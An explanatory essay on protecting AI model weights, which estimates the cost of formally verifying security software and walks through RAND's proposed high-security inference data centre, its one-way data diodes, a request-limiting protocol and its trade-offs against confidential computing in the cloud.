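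Verifying 100,000 lines of the software that protects the weights would take 230 person-years at seL4's rate of 2.3 person-years per thousand lines. This assumes that the code divides into parts of about seL4's size that people can verify separately. If it were one indivisible program, effort would grow with the square of its length, and the work would take more than 2,000 person-years. Even 100,000 lines would be a small part of the software, since an operating system alone can have tens of millions.

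The 2026 results make the lower figure look far too high for writing proofs, since DeepMind's proof about Signal took weeks and CryptoProver's took hours. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, a forum post, concludes more generally that a project like Everest could now take much less time. But the Signal and CryptoProver proofs could draw on earlier analyses or contracts that stated what the code should do, and nobody has a comparable description for an accelerator driver.

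People still have to write or review the specifications, check the formal models against real hardware and keep everything up to date. Suppose this accounts for a fifth of the 230 person-years, and AI does the rest 100 times faster than people could. The total is then:

46 + 184 / 100 ≈ 48 person-years

Making AI another ten times faster would save less than two more person-years. The one-fifth share is an assumption and could be too low, since the compiler and testing took two thirds of the effort for AWS's authorization engine.

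One project could give a better estimate for code that wasn't written with proofs in mind. Galois' *High Voltage* describes how Galois and Math, Inc. are trying to verify the 1,200 lines that set up WireGuard connections in the Linux kernel. A RAND research centre conceived and funded the project. The teams hope to prove that the code follows the protocol's specification and is memory-safe. At seL4's rate, this would take about 2.8 person-years. Comparing that figure with the human time the project needs, including time spent on specifications, would show how much time AI saves on ordinary systems code.

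Even a large saving wouldn't make it practical to verify every layer in its present form. The best places to start are small parts that the others depend on, such as the device that limits outgoing data, the check that releases the key and the permanent part of the root of trust. The remaining software would be easier to verify if there were less of it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes facilities built from minimal, purpose-made components.

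## RAND's plan for a highly secure inference data centre

*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published by RAND in August 2026, proposes facilities that only run models that have already been trained. They are meant to reach Security Level 5, the level for defending against the top operations of the most capable states. The design leaves out as many features as possible and divides the rest into separate parts called realms. RAND uses formal methods for the components on which security depends most, rather than trying to verify the tens of millions of lines of code in an ordinary data centre.

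### Links that carry data one way

Data passes between realms through data diodes, links that carry data in only one direction. A typical diode is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other. The receiving end has no light source, so no software fault or wrong setting there can send anything back. A firewall, by contrast, is a program that an attacker may be able to reconfigure or exploit through a bug.

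Most network software doesn't work over a diode because it relies on the receiver to confirm each packet. Suppose a link loses one packet in 1,000 and the sender transmits every packet three times. If the losses are independent, all three copies of a packet are lost one time in a billion. A 1 TB model sent in packets of 1,000 bytes has a billion packets, so on average one would be missing. The receiver can detect the gap but can't request the packet again. Engineers therefore have to use stronger error correction, send the file again or carry it in on a disk.

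A diode also controls only the direction of data, not its content. The diode that brings questions in can't leak the weights, but it can deliver a malicious question. Answers leave through a second diode, which blocks an attacker's incoming commands but can still let the weights out. A centre that answers questions needs both diodes, so it also needs rules about what data may pass through them.

### One request from entry to answer

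This example uses a simplified layout that follows RAND's principles but is not RAND's own plan. An emergency planner asks which roads a flood would close. The centre has three realms, Entry, Model and Exit, and every link is a diode. Entry sends the question text to Model and the request number to Exit. Model sends its answer to Exit, which sends it to the planner.

| Step | What could go wrong | What stops it |
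|---|---|---|
| The planner's terminal signs the question and sends it | Somebody forges a question, or a packet gets lost | Entry checks the signature; the terminal sends several copies |
| Entry checks the question and gives it a number | A malformed question takes over the checking program | A proof that the program is memory-safe and passes on only well-formed questions |
| Model computes an answer | Hacked or faulty software hides part of the weights in it | Model can send data only to Exit, in answers of a fixed size |
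| Exit matches the answer to the number and encrypts it for the planner | A request gets two answers, or the wrong person gets one | A proof about the protocol between the realms |
| The terminal decrypts the answer | Malware on the terminal copies it | Nothing inside the centre |

Model can't send anything to Entry, so an attacker who controls Model can't approve extra requests. If Entry approves at most 10,000 a day, the protocol should keep the following statement true:

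answers sent ≤ requests approved ≤ 10,000 per day

If each answer is 8,000 bytes, at most 80 MB can leave the centre each day. Stealing a 1 TB model this way would take 12,500 days, or about 34 years, and the thief would also need the keys of users who receive the answers. This limit is far lower than the 10 GB a day in the previous section, but it suits a centre with few users.

A protocol like this can fail in ways that are easy to miss:

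1. Entry approves request 17.
2. Model sends an answer, and Exit passes it on.
3. Exit loses power before it records that request 17 is finished.
4. After the restart, hacked software in Model sends another "answer" to request 17, and Exit passes that on too.

An attacker who could keep causing restarts at the right moment could send out any amount of data. A model checker would probably find this sequence quickly, since the sequence needs only one request. The fix is for Exit to record that the request is finished before it sends the answer. A power cut between the two steps would then lose the answer, and the planner would have to ask again. A proof assistant could extend the result from a few requests to any number.

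### Weights, algorithms and users' data

RAND wants formally verified protocols between realms to help protect the weights, the algorithms and the data that users send. Its summary lists confidentiality and integrity as the goals but doesn't name any proof tools. The three secrets need different theorems, because a limit on outgoing data protects only large secrets, such as the weights. A 10,000-byte description of how a model works would fit into two of the answers above, and so would a list of names from another user's question.

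To protect these small secrets, the proof has to cover what happens inside Model. For users' data, a suitable theorem would resemble the confidentiality rule for AWS's isolation engine and state that one user's answer doesn't depend on what another user has asked. Ordinary inference servers may violate this rule even when they work as intended, because they often process several users' questions together to save time. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting about checking claims about AI systems, notes that accelerators can give different results when they add the same numbers in a different order. If one user's question changes that order, it can slightly change another user's answer. A centre could process questions one at a time and clear the memory in between, but it would serve fewer people with the same hardware.

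Algorithms are even harder to protect, because every answer depends on them. In practice, the centre has to keep attackers from ever controlling the software in Model. Keeping that software small and fixed makes this more realistic, but the accelerator's driver and firmware remain large and partly secret.

Other protections don't come from proofs about software. Somebody has to check in person that the diodes point the right way and that no other cable leaves the building. Restricted access and a small staff reduce the number of people an attacker could bribe. Hardware can also arrive with something hidden inside. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, the think tank IAPS recommends that the US government map the supply chains of AI data centres and discourage buying components for them from China.

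A computer can also leak data through radio waves, power use or sound. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* considers a state that hides equipment inside servers, and argues that defences become much cheaper if they are allowed to let very small amounts of data through. That makes sense for weights, because 1 TB would take about 250 years to leak at 1,000 bits a second. But a 10,000-byte description of an algorithm would leak in 80 seconds at that rate, so a centre that also protects algorithms needs much stricter shielding.

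In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) design a gateway that could help at the outer edge. It removes signals hidden in the traffic's timing and electrical properties, and data hidden in the headers of network packets. It also records a hash of everything that enters or leaves. The gateway is meant for inspectors checking compliance with an international agreement on AI, but a data centre's owner could use the same records to investigate a suspected theft.

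### From concept to circuit

RAND calls its method "concept-to-circuit". The method emphasises minimal features built for one purpose, with formal methods for the components that need the most assurance. The name suggests that engineers carry a security requirement from the first sketch of the system down to the hardware. In the example above, the chain could look like this:

1. **Concept:** nothing leaves Model except answers.
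2. **Architecture:** Model has one outgoing link, and it leads to Exit.
3. **Protocol:** Exit sends at most one answer per approved request.
4. **Circuit:** the receiver in Exit has no part that could transmit to Model.

Each level should guarantee what the level above needs. This is the idea behind refinement, although the last link here relies on inspection instead of a proof about a program.

Slides from March 2026, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), show more clearly how engineers might decide which features to leave out. Comer and Young describe how they planned an AI data centre that could resist attacks by a state. Comer works at RAND, and the restrictions in the slides closely match those in the August report, so the two documents are probably related. The method is based on STPA, a safety-engineering technique that starts with the losses a system must prevent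 instead of a list of known attacks. Comer and Young listed the steps the centre has to perform, removed unnecessary steps and features "aggressively", and then defined what each remaining controller may do. They repeated this at finer levels of detail.

Remote management shows why the order matters. Engineers who start with an ordinary server have to protect its remote-management computer with passwords, monitoring and updates, and perhaps a proof that it can't access the weights. If they first ask whether the centre needs remote management, they may be able to remove it. Someone then has to walk to the machine when it fails, but nobody has to verify the management software.

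Comer and Young chose a centre that:

- tolerates delays and interruptions
- runs fixed software without networking
- uses custom equipment
- restricts what people may bring in
- needs very few staff on site

The slides conclude that adding controls to general-purpose systems has "limited upside". They include praise from an executive and report that the process let leaders agree on a strategy in two days instead of two months. They don't compare how the finished design and an ordinary one perform under attack.

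### What "today" means

RAND states that such centres "can be implemented today using proven technologies", but it also recommends that interested organisations begin detailed design and prototyping. This implies that the centre needs no scientific breakthrough, but not that a government could order one from an existing plan.

The claim is most convincing for the parts. Diodes are ordinary products, and defence agencies have long used guarded links between networks with different levels of secrecy, though usually without formal proofs. People have verified a small kernel, seL4, and programs like those in Entry and Exit would also be small. The claim is less convincing for the software in Model, because nobody has published a proof of a complete inference server or accelerator driver.

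Building a complex secure system from secure and insecure components also presents various challenges, as Weissman and Levin (2011) report in *Lessons Learned from Building a High-Assurance Crypto Gateway*. RAND's centre would also combine secure and insecure components. In the example, the proof about Exit relies on Entry giving each request a different number, so somebody has to prove that too.

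Citing RAND's 2024 report on model weights, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that protecting weights against the most capable states could take many years. The 2024 report dealt with whole AI companies, whose staff build and change models, while the new design covers only finished models in one special building. The warning and the claim about the new design can both be true if the hard part is securing the rest of the company.

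Construction would still take time. The SL5 Task Force, a group writing a standard for this level of security, started with measures that companies have to plan years ahead, such as constructing facilities and buying hardware. RAND's summary gives no price or schedule for a centre. The nearest estimate is from Cankaya and colleagues, who expect a demonstration version of their gateway, one part of the centre, to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. A tested product would cost more, and the estimate excludes the building, the accelerators and the proofs about other components.

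*AI Security Priorities* proposes a more radical version of the same idea, a tamper-resistant "secure weight module" that would store the weights and do all the computation itself. It would contain no general-purpose software layers, and ordinary software could use it only through a few hardware-enforced commands. This could protect the weights even in a building that many people enter. But someone would first have to design and manufacture a new kind of accelerator, whereas RAND's plan puts existing accelerators in a protected building.

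### Services the centre can't offer

RAND accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A planner who needs one careful answer can wait for it, but a model that searches the web or runs programs on a customer's computer must exchange data with the outside many times during a single task. Each exchange would pass through Exit and Entry and use some of the daily allowance.

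A new model is a smaller problem, provided it has the same structure as the old one. Three copies of a 1 TB model would take about seven hours to cross a diode that carries a billion bits a second. Engineers don't have to redo the proofs if they cover all possible weights, as the output theorem in the previous section does. They still have to check that the new weights came from the right source and that nobody changed them on the way.

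A model with a new structure may need different software. "Fixed software" then becomes a serious restriction, because the owner has to repeat the affected proofs and reviews before installing the new software. A company that often changes how its models work might always run an older model in the secure centre than in its public service.

Training is harder to fit into RAND's design because researchers change their code, inspect results and restart failed runs, and the design depends on none of that happening. Researchers also know the algorithms, and a diode can't stop them from sharing what they know. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, discuss limits on remote work, travel and communication, and warn that some measures may need government support and years of preparation. Existing rules offer little help because, according to the think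 tank FAI, the most commonly used security standards were not designed for AI training.

The weights therefore exist at a less protected site before they reach the secure centre. A thief can steal them from the training site if it keeps a copy, or from an ordinary cloud if the company also runs the model there. As elsiejang1 points out in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, the weights are only as safe as the weakest chip or site that handles them. For a model with a public version, RAND's centre could still protect government users' questions and prevent sabotage, but it would do little to keep the weights secret. To protect the weights, the owner would have to secure the model's training and keep the model out of less secure sites.

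### Verifying the cloud instead

The best argument for verifying existing cloud software is that people already use it. Improving it can protect millions of customers without a new building, and companies can adopt the improvements one component at a time, as Firefox did with verified cryptography. Customers also have a reason to ask for verification. Kang (2026), in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, explains that many AI services promise "zero data retention" but give users no evidence that their software complies. In November 2026 the security firm Dragos reported evidence of privacy failures at several providers, some involving requests covered by such a promise. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many AI services, then removed 125 of their endpoints from its zero-retention list.

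AI companies have mostly invested in confidential computing, which combines protected hardware with attestation. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the Canadian company Cohere has added it to a service that gives each customer a separate copy of the model. Cohere also plans to publish all the software that runs the service, so that auditors can check whether it stores or leaks data. Published software could also be a starting point for a proof. According to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026), OpenAI announced in November that it was testing private inference. But one of the three providers that OpenRouter apparently disconnected offered only services with this kind of protection. One case proves little, though attestation alone has never shown that the attested program is safe.

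Confidential computing is less suited to protecting the weights of the largest models from theft by a state. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes current versions as typically impractical for models of several terabytes and weak against sophisticated physical attacks. Support also varies between accelerators. Verifying the cloud's software would fix none of these problems, because they lie in the hardware and the building.

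RAND's design can limit the damage from many undiscovered faults, because a hacked accelerator still can't send more data than Exit allows. It also reduces the number of proofs enough that a small team could plausibly write and maintain them. This seems a better choice than trying to verify an ordinary cloud if the model's theft would be a national security problem and its users can live with the restrictions. It would be the wrong choice for a public chatbot, since most of the features that RAND removes are the ones customers pay for.

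The two approaches can share components. The AI security company Irregular points out that RAND's 2024 report strongly recommends confidential computing, when available, at the two highest security levels. A verified program for checking questions or releasing keys could run in either kind of data centre. RAND's centre could also be a good place to use such programs first, because they would run there for years without changes.

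No government or AI company appears to have announced a pilot, but the subject has official attention in the United States. At a July workshop held by the standards agency NIST (2026), Lisa Thiergart presented the SL5 Task Force's proposed standard, and a RAND researcher spoke about one for Level 3. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) explains that NIST's draft on AI data centres implements the government's call for high-security standards, but the draft's recommendations are basic. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington should treat the security of leading AI companies as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision. If it did, it could commission the first centre for its own use and would not need to persuade ordinary customers to accept the restrictions.
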